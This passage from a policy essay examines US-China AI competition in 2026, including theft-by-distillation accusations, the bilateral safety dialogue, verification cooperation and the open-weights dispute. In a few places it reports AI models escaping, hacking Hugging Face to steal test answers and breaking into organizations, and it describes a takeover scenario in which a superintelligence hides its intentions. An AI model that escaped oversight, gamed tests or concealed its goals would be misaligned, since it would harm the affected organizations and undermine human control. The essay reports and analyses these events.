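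False alarms and missed threats would both be dangerous. If China stockpiled chips for an ordinary cloud computing program, American spies might mistake this for a push toward superintelligence and recommend an attack. If they missed a real push, the deterrent would fail. Each government would also have good reason to hide its progress and catch the other's spies. A spy who gets close enough to measure a rival's progress can often steal its secrets too, so spying meant to keep the peace could speed up the race.

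Arnold's own proposals make this harder to solve. Classified methods and security clearances would protect American models, but they would leave China unsure what the United States was building. Arnold wants both sides to track more signs of progress, such as new algorithms, and to agree on clear thresholds for action. Those are sensible improvements, but strict security would keep new algorithms secret.

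The Modern War Institute at West Point published a similar doubt that governments would recognize the critical threshold before a rival crossed it. *Refining MAIM*, published by MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, objects that the strategy's red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor. It also doubts that sabotage would stop a project for long, and the threat of sabotage would be less credible if its effects were brief.

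Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead in AI into a permanent advantage. They argue that governments will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, and that policy can only make the threats more stable. MIRI agrees that governments can't be expected to do nothing. If they are right, a country that plans to make its labs impenetrable should at least consider how its rival will react to no longer being able to see inside them.

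### Whether there is a race to make worse

Khlaaf and Myers West call the race with China "supposed", while Hendrycks and colleagues take the rivalry for granted. They disagree partly because "race" can mean several things. AI companies are certainly competing for customers, and the American and Chinese governments are competing for technological leadership. It is less clear that either government is trying to build superintelligence before the other. In December 2024, Katzke and Futerman judged that the usual American aim was a general lead over China, and that calls for a Manhattan Project for AI had not yet had much influence on military or industrial policy.

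The competition for AI leadership is older than the campaign about weight theft. China announced its Made in China 2025 industrial plan in 2015 and a national plan for AI in 2017. Arnold thinks the United States has probably been watching Chinese AI closely since the 2015 plan. *Situational Awareness* can't have started the rivalry, because both plans came years before it.

The companies would have reason to race even if China had no AI industry. In Gan's model, three labs compete for a commercial prize, and there is no foreign government. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said in January 2026 that they would prefer to slow down if every competitor did. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In September he publicly called for slowing development so that safety research could catch up, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk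 soon expressed support. They may not have meant it, but their statements fit a trust dilemma better than a prisoner's dilemma.

The two-player models also omit other developers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programs on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Many of those programs may never have been serious contenders, but if the United States and China agreed to slow down, they would still have to consider whoever was in third place.

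Some statements are more likely than others to worsen the existing rivalry between the United States and China. Beijing learns little from a warning that Chinese spies are stealing American models, but a promise to use AI to dominate China gives it a new reason to hurry. Katzke and Futerman point to Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which he wanted democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Aschenbrenner argued for both stopping spies and military dominance in the same essay series, but it is possible to argue for better security without arguing for dominance.

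Talk of a race can also lead a government to waste the extra time that better security provides. Hadshar and Davidson share Futerman's worry that a government trying to beat China will find it harder to pause, even with a longer lead. In a small example, Trump rejected 90-day government reviews to protect the US lead, and he made that argument without needing to mention theft.

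## What accusations of theft do to cooperation between governments

Two governments that want to slow AI development together must trust some of what they tell each other, and critics of the security framing expect accusations of theft to destroy that trust. The events of 2026 offer a partial test, because American companies and officials accused one Chinese AI company after another of theft in the same months that Washington and Beijing were setting up talks on AI safety.

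The main accusations were about distillation, not stolen weights. Distillation requires only the answers a model gives its customers, so better-guarded servers would not have stopped it.

### The accusations, from February to July

American suspicions went back at least two years. In 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to the Chinese company DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. After DeepSeek's R1 model surprised Washington in January 2025, David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

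OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made detailed accusations in February 2026. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' answers and used third-party routers to get around its restrictions. Google described similar attempts on its Gemini models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot, and about 150,000, or less than 1%, to DeepSeek, the most famous of the three.

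Anthropic said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It also said it had detected MiniMax's activity while it was still under way, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Such specific claims are more credible than a general complaint, and Anthropic said other companies had corroborated some of them. But Anthropic described its records without publishing them, so outsiders can't check who was behind the accounts. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much a Chinese model improved from them, which Just Security concedes is hard to measure from outside.

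Anthropic raised concerns about both safety and rivalry with China. It warned that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, such as its refusal to help make biological weapons. Anthropic also supports limits on chip exports to preserve America's lead, and it argued that distillation lets Chinese labs close the gap by other means. It added that distilling on this scale takes advanced chips, so the accusations strengthened the case for the limits.

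The White House joined the accusations in April, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, named China in a memo on foreign distillation campaigns, ASIS International reported. The State Department told its embassies to draw attention to intellectual property theft by Chinese AI companies, including Moonshot, according to a Reuters report cited by Quartz (2026).

Anthropic then made a larger accusation in a June 10 letter to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee. It alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April 22 and June 5, or about 640,000 a day. Anthropic warned that distillation would help China match Mythos Preview's abilities sooner. Alibaba did not immediately respond, according to a report carried by Euronext.

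Anthropic wanted the government's help, but Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out in Fortune that existing export controls didn't cover unauthorized distillation. Two days after the letter's date, the Commerce Department used those controls against Anthropic.

On July 16 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said was more capable than any rival except Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Six days later Kratsios wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*.

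The dates limit how much Fable 5 could have contributed to K3. Fable had been available for about 18 days when K3 came out, three in June before the government shut it down and the rest in July. That is hardly enough time to build a 2.8-trillion-parameter model around its answers. But developers can also use another model's answers to refine a nearly finished model, and if Anthropic is right about MiniMax, a prepared lab can switch to distilling a different model in a day. Kratsios could be right that Moonshot distilled Fable even if most of K3's ability came from elsewhere.

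### Threats and Beijing's reply

The same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" when covert distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). American companies need a license to supply controlled technology to anyone on the Entity List.

Bessent's wording implied that some distillation isn't theft. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, and the law on distilling someone else's is unsettled. Just Security, which favors sanctions, calls it a "novel question" whether a model's answers can be trade secrets. It also acknowledges that American companies are open to a charge of hypocrisy, since they trained their models on data scraped from the internet.

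China's Ministry of Commerce replied on July 27 in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The spokesperson said the accusations had no evidence or legal basis and called them "hegemonic behavior". The spokesperson also argued that Chinese models had followed American ones too quickly for distillation to explain them, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The spokesperson said China would take "all measures necessary" to defend its interests, but ended by asking the United States for more dialogue on AI.

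The argument about speed has some force for K3, given the dates, but it looks weak as a general denial. In November, people familiar with the Chinese company Z.AI said its next flagship model was late, and one of them attributed this partly to American safeguards against distillation becoming more effective, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Those safeguards shouldn't delay a lab that didn't distill American models. The sources are anonymous, and Z.AI isn't Moonshot, but this evidence comes from people close to a Chinese company rather than from its American competitors.

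It also suggests that companies can protect themselves better than Just Security assumed when it called their technical defenses insufficient. If so, a government can put off sanctions, and the retaliation they might provoke, without leaving its companies helpless. Just Security argues that China's most damaging reply would be to restrict exports of critical minerals, so it advises officials to escalate in stages, say what would end the pressure, and talk about documented conduct "rather than strategic rivalry". Even an advocate of sanctions therefore sees a risk in the rhetoric that critics of the security framing dislike.

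### The talks that went ahead

Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in mid-May, between the April memo and the June letter, and their governments agreed to start new talks on AI safety. According to Fudan University (2026), the meeting made the two countries' discussion of AI more pragmatic. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, American specialists were less sure what the new talks would deliver.

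In July former American officials defended the talks on security grounds, saying the meetings would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That argument is a good way to win support for the talks from people who distrust China, but it also gives Chinese officials who hear it a reason to say less.

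The July accusations didn't end the plan. On September 20, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency", according to *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026).

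Xi visited Washington that week. The two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to use Trump's term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But China's State Council called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in the statement quoted by *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two announcements otherwise match closely.

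By mid-November the channel was still mostly a plan. Neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent had said a week earlier that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep humans in control of them.

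Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, but it gives little detail and does not explain the phrase. Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In 2024 Xi and President Biden had made a narrower pledge, that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

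A new American rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, requiring licenses meant to keep Chinese companies from getting large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in other countries' data centers. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. Ng (2026) writes in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two leaders were friendly in Shenzhen, but the dispute over chips and export controls remained.

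Accusations of theft, and even threats of sanctions, did not keep the two governments from talking, so the strong version of the critics' prediction failed. A weaker version, that accusations make talks less productive, may still be right, because the talks have produced little that would require either side to give anything up. An alert about an accident requires no inspection and no limit on what either country builds. But the accusations are only one possible reason why the talks have produced so little. The rivalry over chips is older than the distillation dispute, and Trump opposed slowing down in any case.

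### Whether a shared threat helps

Fear of powerful hacking tools probably helped start the talks. The Beijing summit came a month after Anthropic announced that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos, then became the main American voice on AI talks with China. The channel he proposed is also suited to managing that danger. If an escaped model hacked a Chinese bank, as one hacked an American startup in July, Beijing might mistake it for an American attack unless someone in Washington could quickly explain what had happened.

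Experts interviewed for *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) saw room for the two countries to cooperate on shared software weaknesses, even with the accusations of theft. Both countries depend on software with flaws that a model like Mythos can find, so both have reason to want a warning even if relations are poor.

A broader appeal to safety was less successful. In September, Trump resisted calls from Amodei and other AI executives to slow development, saying that a slowdown would help China catch up. But within weeks his administration had agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel.

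The same president accepted the security argument and rejected the safety argument in the same month, but framing may not explain the difference, because the two requests also differed in how much the United States would have to give up. Slowing down might lose the country its lead, while a hotline requires almost no sacrifice. A fair test would need a request for a small sacrifice in the name of humanity, or for a large one in the name of national security.

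The security threat seems to have made talks easier for an administration that disliked regulation, but talks could also start without it. American and Chinese officials held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, two years before Mythos caused alarm. The September agreement also followed weeks of calls for stricter regulation from prominent people in technology and politics, which may have helped bring it about.

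Trump objected to an American slowdown that China would not join. His objection is weaker against a joint slowdown that each side could verify.

Official Chinese statements give some reason to think Beijing would discuss it. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

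In Sears's terms, the essay treats humanity as the thing under threat, even though it appeared after nine months of American accusations. This is evidence against the idea that talk of theft makes the other side stop thinking about dangers to everyone. But an essay in a party journal is not a negotiating position, and other Chinese commentary was more suspicious. According to Asia Times, state media and commentators said before the September summit that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They expected tighter controls to follow and thought these would only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient.

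### Which safety research rivals could share

Governments that distrust each other can still cooperate when doing so reveals little. In the early 1960s the United States told the Soviet Union about the basic design of permissive action links, which prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. Both sides gained from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

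Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, looked for AI research with the same advantage. For each of four areas, they asked whether cooperation could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal sensitive information, or give someone a chance to commit sabotage.

| Area | Example | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
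| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a company used to train a model | Inspectors learn about a data center's equipment and its weak points |
| Shared protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | Countries write standards that favor their own companies |
| Infrastructure | Building a computing cluster for joint safety research | A partner uses it to build dangerous systems, or tampers with it |
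| Evaluation | Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | The tests teach a rival how to draw out dangerous abilities |

Verification and protocols came out best. Verification means checking a claim that someone has already made. If a lab states that it trained a model on a certain set of data, a verifier only has to confirm or refute that statement, whereas an evaluator trying to find out what the data was would learn something new. The parties can also limit what a verifier sees. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let countries fly unarmed surveillance planes over one another, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

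A country that helps build a verification tool might hide a backdoor in it and use that to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people who find flaws in them.

Protocols are safer because they mostly record what everyone already knows. The study's examples include a common definition of an AI incident and rules on how serious an incident must be before a country reports it, and to whom. The channel that Trump and Xi agreed to has neither, so the two governments could make it useful by doing some of the least risky work on the study's list.

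Evaluation is harder to share, partly because a testing technique can turn into a capability. Asking a model to "think step by step", for example, began as a way to get better answers and later became part of how some models work. Tests of hacking ability may also reveal sensitive information. Bessent still put the assessment of new models on the agenda. The two sides could start with less sensitive subjects, such as whether a model gives false or biased answers.

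Bucknall and colleagues compared the risks of cooperation in each area but not the benefits, and their rankings are judgments rather than experimental results. None of the 22 authors lists a Chinese institution, so a similar group in Beijing might worry about different things. The study also predates Mythos. Bucknall and colleagues warn in a footnote that safeguards on cooperation may stop being enough once people recognize a technology's importance to national security, citing nuclear research as an example. If that happens with AI, there may be less that rivals can safely share.

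### Why inspection may require strong security

Under an agreement to limit AI development, each country would have to check what the other was doing in its largest data centers. An inspector who can check how a company uses its chips may also learn how to steal from it. American officials who think Chinese companies already steal from American labs would be very unlikely to let Chinese inspectors into a poorly protected data center.

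Good security makes that invitation less dangerous. If a lab had the isolated storage and data limits of RAND's SL4, an inspector could count chips or read a tamper-proof meter with no realistic chance of leaving with terabytes of weights. The host would not have to trust the inspector's intentions.

Weak security would also undermine an agreement that both governments kept. If they promised not to release models above some level of hacking ability, a criminal group could defeat the agreement's purpose by stealing one from either country. Each government therefore has an interest in how well the other guards its models. Bucknall and colleagues propose joint work on security standards for weights, including ways for a third party to confirm protections without seeing the weights, much as nuclear inspectors check safeguards.

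Some security measures, such as secret sites and classified training methods, protect a model but also hide the facts an inspector needs. A lab that wants to keep a treaty possible should make its weights very hard to copy while keeping a few facts easy to confirm, such as the number of chips and the amount of computing power each training run uses. Designing a data center this way from the start is easier than opening a secret one to inspectors later.

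Inspection would not address distillation, which happens through customer accounts rather than inside the data center. The dispute that dominated 2026 could therefore continue even if the treaty worked.

### Allies and researchers

The United States also needs its allies for any wider agreement, but the June export controls treated their citizens no better than China's. Anthropic needed a license to serve any foreign national, whether a nurse in London or an officer in Beijing. After the controls ended, Mythos 5 was still limited to selected American organizations.

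An ally that depends on American models to find flaws in its hospitals' software now knows that Washington can cut off its access overnight with a letter. It therefore has a reason to build its own models or use open-weight ones, which nobody can switch off and many of which are Chinese. Meanwhile, China is looking for partners, and Asia Times reports that it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, around a conference in Shanghai in July. But the June order was not a response to distillation, so if it made allies less confident in American models, the accusations against Chinese labs were not the cause.

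Safety researchers worry that accusations of theft will cut them off from Chinese colleagues. These ties were strong before the recent accusations. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, and it still was in 2022, the last year for which Bucknall and colleagues had complete data. Western and Chinese academics have also met at unofficial dialogues, including one in Venice that recommended joint work on verification. In 2024 American and Chinese experts contributed to an international scientific report on AI safety.

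Those figures end before *Situational Awareness* appeared and more than three years before the February accusations, so they can't show whether the campaign about theft has reduced collaboration between researchers. Studies of the China Initiative era give reason to expect some damage. But investigations of individual scientists are more frightening than charges against companies, and most of that research concerned other fields.

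Some barriers to cooperation already exist. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, citing national security, so a Chinese researcher who wants to test its safeguards has to get access another way or test a different model. The Commerce Department put Zhipu, now called Z.AI, on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernize China's military. A proposal in Just Security would add DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, but with an exception for discussions of AI safety and risk. Without that exception, an American researcher might need legal advice before explaining to an engineer at Moonshot how to keep a model from helping someone make a biological weapon.

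## The safety community's neutrality and its critics

Critics of the security framing think it makes the safety community lose its neutrality by adding to suspicions that researchers already face. An American researcher who explains a safeguard to an engineer at the Chinese company Moonshot also has to persuade the engineer that the advice isn't a trick to slow China down. At home, some people suspect safety researchers of serving the military or the big AI companies.

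### What neutrality could mean

A researcher might be neutral in the sense of serving no single state. Advice on keeping a model from helping people make biological weapons is as useful in Beijing as in Washington. So is advice on keeping criminals away from a model's weights, since Chinese labs have weights to protect too. The advice stops being neutral when the adviser gives it to keep America ahead.

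Neutrality can also mean judging a model by what it does, whoever built it. By that standard, July 2026 gave at least as much reason to worry about American models as about a Chinese one. On the day Moonshot released its Chinese model Kimi K3, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that an AI had attacked its systems. The attackers were the OpenAI models whose escape prompted the AI Kill Switch Act, and they had been trying to steal the answers to a hacking test. According to *AISN #78*, a newsletter from the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, they were loose on the internet for several days before OpenAI noticed. Anthropic then looked for similar escapes and found that Claude models had hacked into three organizations.

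Researchers may also want to be believed by more than one political camp. A warning about Chinese spies may please a Republican on a defense committee and put off a Democrat who distrusts the Pentagon.

People can be neutral in one way without being neutral in others. The scientists at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, work for one government, but their findings about flaws in DeepSeek's models are still fair if they test American models the same way. Outsiders could check this if CAISI published both sets of results, but the administration has told it not to.

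There is at least one clear case of lost trust. The physicist Yao Shunyu partly blamed Anthropic's statements about China for his move to Google DeepMind. Most other claims about trust in this dispute are opinions in essays and social media posts, without figures. The Center for AI Safety cites a survey in which 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, but that measures worry about the technology, not trust in the people who warn about it. To measure the framing's effect on trust, researchers would have to show people the same warning with and without the talk of China and ask how much they believed it.

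### What the framing gains

In return, advocates hope that defense-minded officials will listen. Even Werner, who opposes the framing, thought in 2024 that no other framing would win both parties' support for government spending on AI.

By the summer of 2026, other arguments were winning support from both parties. The Center for AI Safety lists three bills from the weeks around the Hugging Face attack, each with a Republican and a Democratic sponsor. Besides the AI Kill Switch Act, it lists the Frontier Act, which would let the government suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a bill to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models.

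Introducing a bill is much easier than passing one, but two of the three had nothing to do with China. Accidents gave advocates another way to get lawmakers' attention, which suggests that they need the China argument less than they did in 2024.

### Critics of corporate and military power

AI ethics researchers mostly study harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination and surveillance. Many of them think talk of catastrophe helps the companies and armed forces that cause those harms. Khlaaf and Myers West make a version of this argument when they accuse safety organizations of helping to loosen military standards.

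These critics think that neutrality between the United States and China isn't enough. A researcher could favor neither country and still take for granted that a few companies will build the technology and decide how people use it. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, made this complaint about two letters from the AI industry, one defending open-weight models and the other asking for ways to slow development. Scott thought the letters seemed contradictory but pointed toward the same future.

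*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter published on July 28, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), all 1,134 original signatories, including Amodei, worked for companies building frontier models.

Scott has a point, since people rarely sign letters asking whether their employers should have so much power. But the signatories wanted something that could restrain those employers. They also acknowledged that no company or country could easily slow down alone, which is a reason to work with China. They addressed one government, but their proposal didn't depend on it winning the AI race.

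In October, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined 400 scientists in calling for an international regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). They also wanted AI breaches made public, which would embarrass the companies. Their appeal is harder to dismiss as the industry's own view. It shows that two years after *Situational Awareness*, prominent scientists were still willing to describe AI as a problem for every country.

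### The letter that Anthropic didn't sign

The quarrel over open-weight models followed the release of Kimi K3. Within days, the White House was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic were warning officials about powerful open-weight models in general, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

On July 24 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share a letter defending open models. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune that the letter had 25 corporate signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, though both mostly sell closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By August 3 more than 270 companies and organizations had signed, but Anthropic had not.

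The letter in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open models let universities and small firms build on advanced AI without training their own, and let customers adapt the models and avoid depending on one supplier. Its signatories concede that nobody can recall weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they say that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They expect attackers to use advanced AI, so they want defenders to have models of comparable ability.

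The signatories also defended distillation, two days after the White House accused Moonshot of using it to copy Anthropic's Fable. They wanted lawmakers to address unlawful extraction with targeted measures, without restricting a technique that developers use all the time. The programmer Simon Willison thought the defense of distillation was the letter's one surprise (Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*).

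### Amodei's reply

Amodei answered on July 27 in a statement that Anthropic published. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He also argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would address neither of his main worries.

The greater worry was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than the United States and use them for permanent military superiority or extreme repression. The most dangerous such model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and security services, and a rule about what American companies may download would have no effect on it.

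His second worry was that people would use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models would have serious alignment problems. He thought open-weight models might be riskier than closed ones here, wherever they came from, because it is hard to put safeguards on them or monitor their use. But criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so a ban that applies to those businesses wouldn't stop them.

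Amodei proposed limits on selling advanced chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disputed the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that in biology an attacker might quickly turn widely available materials into a virus that could cause a pandemic, while a defense would take years even in the best case.

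The statement shows how hard it is to be neutral on one question and partisan on another. Amodei's proposed tests would apply equally to Chinese and American models, and he admitted that they would work only if China took part. He thought China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons out of self-interest. Yet his first priority was keeping China behind, so Chinese officials would be weighing a safety proposal from someone who also wanted to deny them chips. They might accept it anyway, as the Soviet Union accepted arms control from an enemy, but they would have good reason to look for a hidden purpose.

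### Whether the danger is a pretext

Advocates of open models suspected that Anthropic was protecting its business. A company that can download a model almost as good as Claude has less reason to pay for Claude. The Next Web quoted one critic who thought Anthropic held back because open weights compete "with their corporate economic strategy". Kai-Fu Lee, who founded a Chinese open-model company, wrote that the missing signatures were far more interesting than the ones on the letter.

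Some critics think Amodei in effect supports a ban on open-weight models, despite his denial. In the headline of *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) adds that the company just wants to ban everything that makes the models good. He also compared the talk of banning Chinese models to the campaign against TikTok, in which he thought politicians had mixed national security claims with fear of China.

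Amodei's wording does not rule out this suspicion. He called open-weight models a public good if they lack dangerous capabilities, but a mandatory test that no capable open model could pass would effectively ban the best ones. He wanted testing to decide whether developers could make such models safe, and he mentioned research that might help. This will do little to reassure readers who expect every strong model to fail.

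The charge that he wanted to shut out competitors fits his position less well. Keeping Chinese models out of American businesses would have directly helped Anthropic's sales, and he opposed it. His other proposals would also weaken Chinese competitors, but the limits on chips would reduce Nvidia's sales and would not stop an American company from releasing its own weights.

The other side had a financial interest too. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, an issue of an AI newsletter, argued that many signatories wanted models to be cheap because they sell what people need to use them. Customers who get a model for free have more to spend on Nvidia's chips or Microsoft's cloud computing. The Center for AI Safety noted that several signatories used Chinese models themselves. OpenAI, which had been warning officials about open models that week, signed within days of the letter's release, and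 Mowshowitz took this as evidence that signing required no sacrifice.

In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), the computer scientist Yoav Artzi complained that self-interest on all sides had largely taken over the debate and hidden its real complications. That seems right. Almost everyone involved stood to gain from their position, so their motives are a poor guide to whether open models help attackers more than defenders.

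David Sacks, one of the opponents of regulation who criticized the labs' warnings about open models, insisted that the letter asked only for open-source AI to be allowed. Mowshowitz replied that in practice "allowed" meant subsidized and exempt from the restrictions that closed models face.

Another objection is that labs invite nationalization when they compare their products to nuclear weapons. Peter Girnus had made a similar point about Anthropic after the June export controls. Spencer Ackerman's case for confiscating the companies lends this some support, because he uses the developers' own warnings to argue for it. When the government banned foreign robots, the policy writer Dean Ball asked whether one critic of the labs would now want robot companies nationalized "in exchange for this policy favor". The jibe implies that some people saw public ownership as a fair exchange for protecting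 American AI from Chinese competition.

These arguments show how a lab's words can help people who want to take it over, but they don't show that those words led the government to act. Officials acted against Anthropic in June after hearing about a particular jailbreak. A lab that believes its model is dangerous would also do more harm by hiding the danger than by describing it too vividly.

Anthropic's record on national security did not win over everyone in defense either. *Anthropic's Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir's Karp* (Revell, 2026) reports that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, criticized Anthropic's stance on open models. Palantir had signed the letter, so the supporters of open-weight models included a military supplier.

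### The split among safety advocates

Some supporters of open models blamed the wider safety community for the threat of a ban. Scott Alexander, a blogger in that community, thought this guess was reasonable but mistaken. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, he wrote that most safety organizations had stayed quietly neutral on the question and that he knew of none that made it central to its work. This is one well-connected person's impression, and he invited readers to correct it.

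Alexander doubted that open-weight AI could last, but he didn't want safety advocates to fight it. He reasoned that governments rarely act before a disaster and often overreact after one. If criminals use open models for hacking, they will probably do a few billion dollars of damage, and then the government will step in. A terrorist with slightly better tools will probably kill a few people before anyone kills thousands. But a superintelligent AI that wanted to take over would hide its intentions until it was ready to win. Alexander wanted advocates to save their political capital and goodwill for that danger.

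He acknowledged a weakness in the argument. Biological terrorism is rare and AI is improving fast, so the first attack might come only after the tools were extremely powerful. But he thought it more likely that attacks would become more frequent as they became deadlier, and that hacking alone would alarm people.

Mowshowitz agreed that smaller disasters would probably come first. But he had just watched people shrug off the attack on Hugging Face, and he feared that nobody would act until something catastrophic happened. He also thought an advanced open-weight model could not be made safe, because users can remove its restrictions. If such a model were already on thousands of computers, a government could control it only by watching its users. Mowshowitz therefore thought that holding back a few models early might leave everyone freer later, whereas the usual worry is that safety measures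 will increase state power.

Alexander's plan protects the community's neutrality better in the short run. He wanted advocates to state their predictions honestly and to admit when a policy they supported for other reasons would hurt open models. A programmer who relies on those models might still disagree with the advocates but would have less reason to suspect them of deception.

Anton Leicht doubted that the advocates' choice mattered much. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that the letter opposed an agenda that "mostly doesn't exist", because states won't tolerate the release of some capabilities. He had moved away from his 2025 warning about self-fulfilling predictions and now gave much more weight to the technology itself.

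Others in the field were friendlier to openness. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, signed Huang's letter, as did EleutherAI, a research group known for releasing open models. Such researchers often need the weights, since a company's online service gives them only the model's answers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report published months before the dispute, proposed deciding how openly to release each model based on its demonstrated safety and the risks of its use, criteria that do not include the developer's nationality.

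### What Congress made of Chinese open models

On November 20 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies they examined used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. These companies included Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. DoorDash had also signed the July letter.

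The full report, released by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), compares Chinese AI models to Huawei equipment. In 2012 a House committee warned that equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. The chairmen fear that Chinese models will spread the same way, with state support keeping prices low until customers depend on the models. They also argue that much of China's apparent progress comes from distilling American models.

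The comparison is imperfect, because a company can run a downloaded model on its own computers, where the developer can't switch it off. The chairmen answer that a model is harder to find than a radio on a cell tower. Someone can adapt it, rename it and build it into another product, along with any hidden flaws.

Their most alarming evidence is an American developer's report in September that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools by itself, about as well as Mythos Preview. Anyone could strip out its safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing. The chairmen concluded that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. But Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview only five months earlier, so the gap had barely changed from the six months that Alexander assumed in August. However, a model five months behind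 the best could now do more damage.

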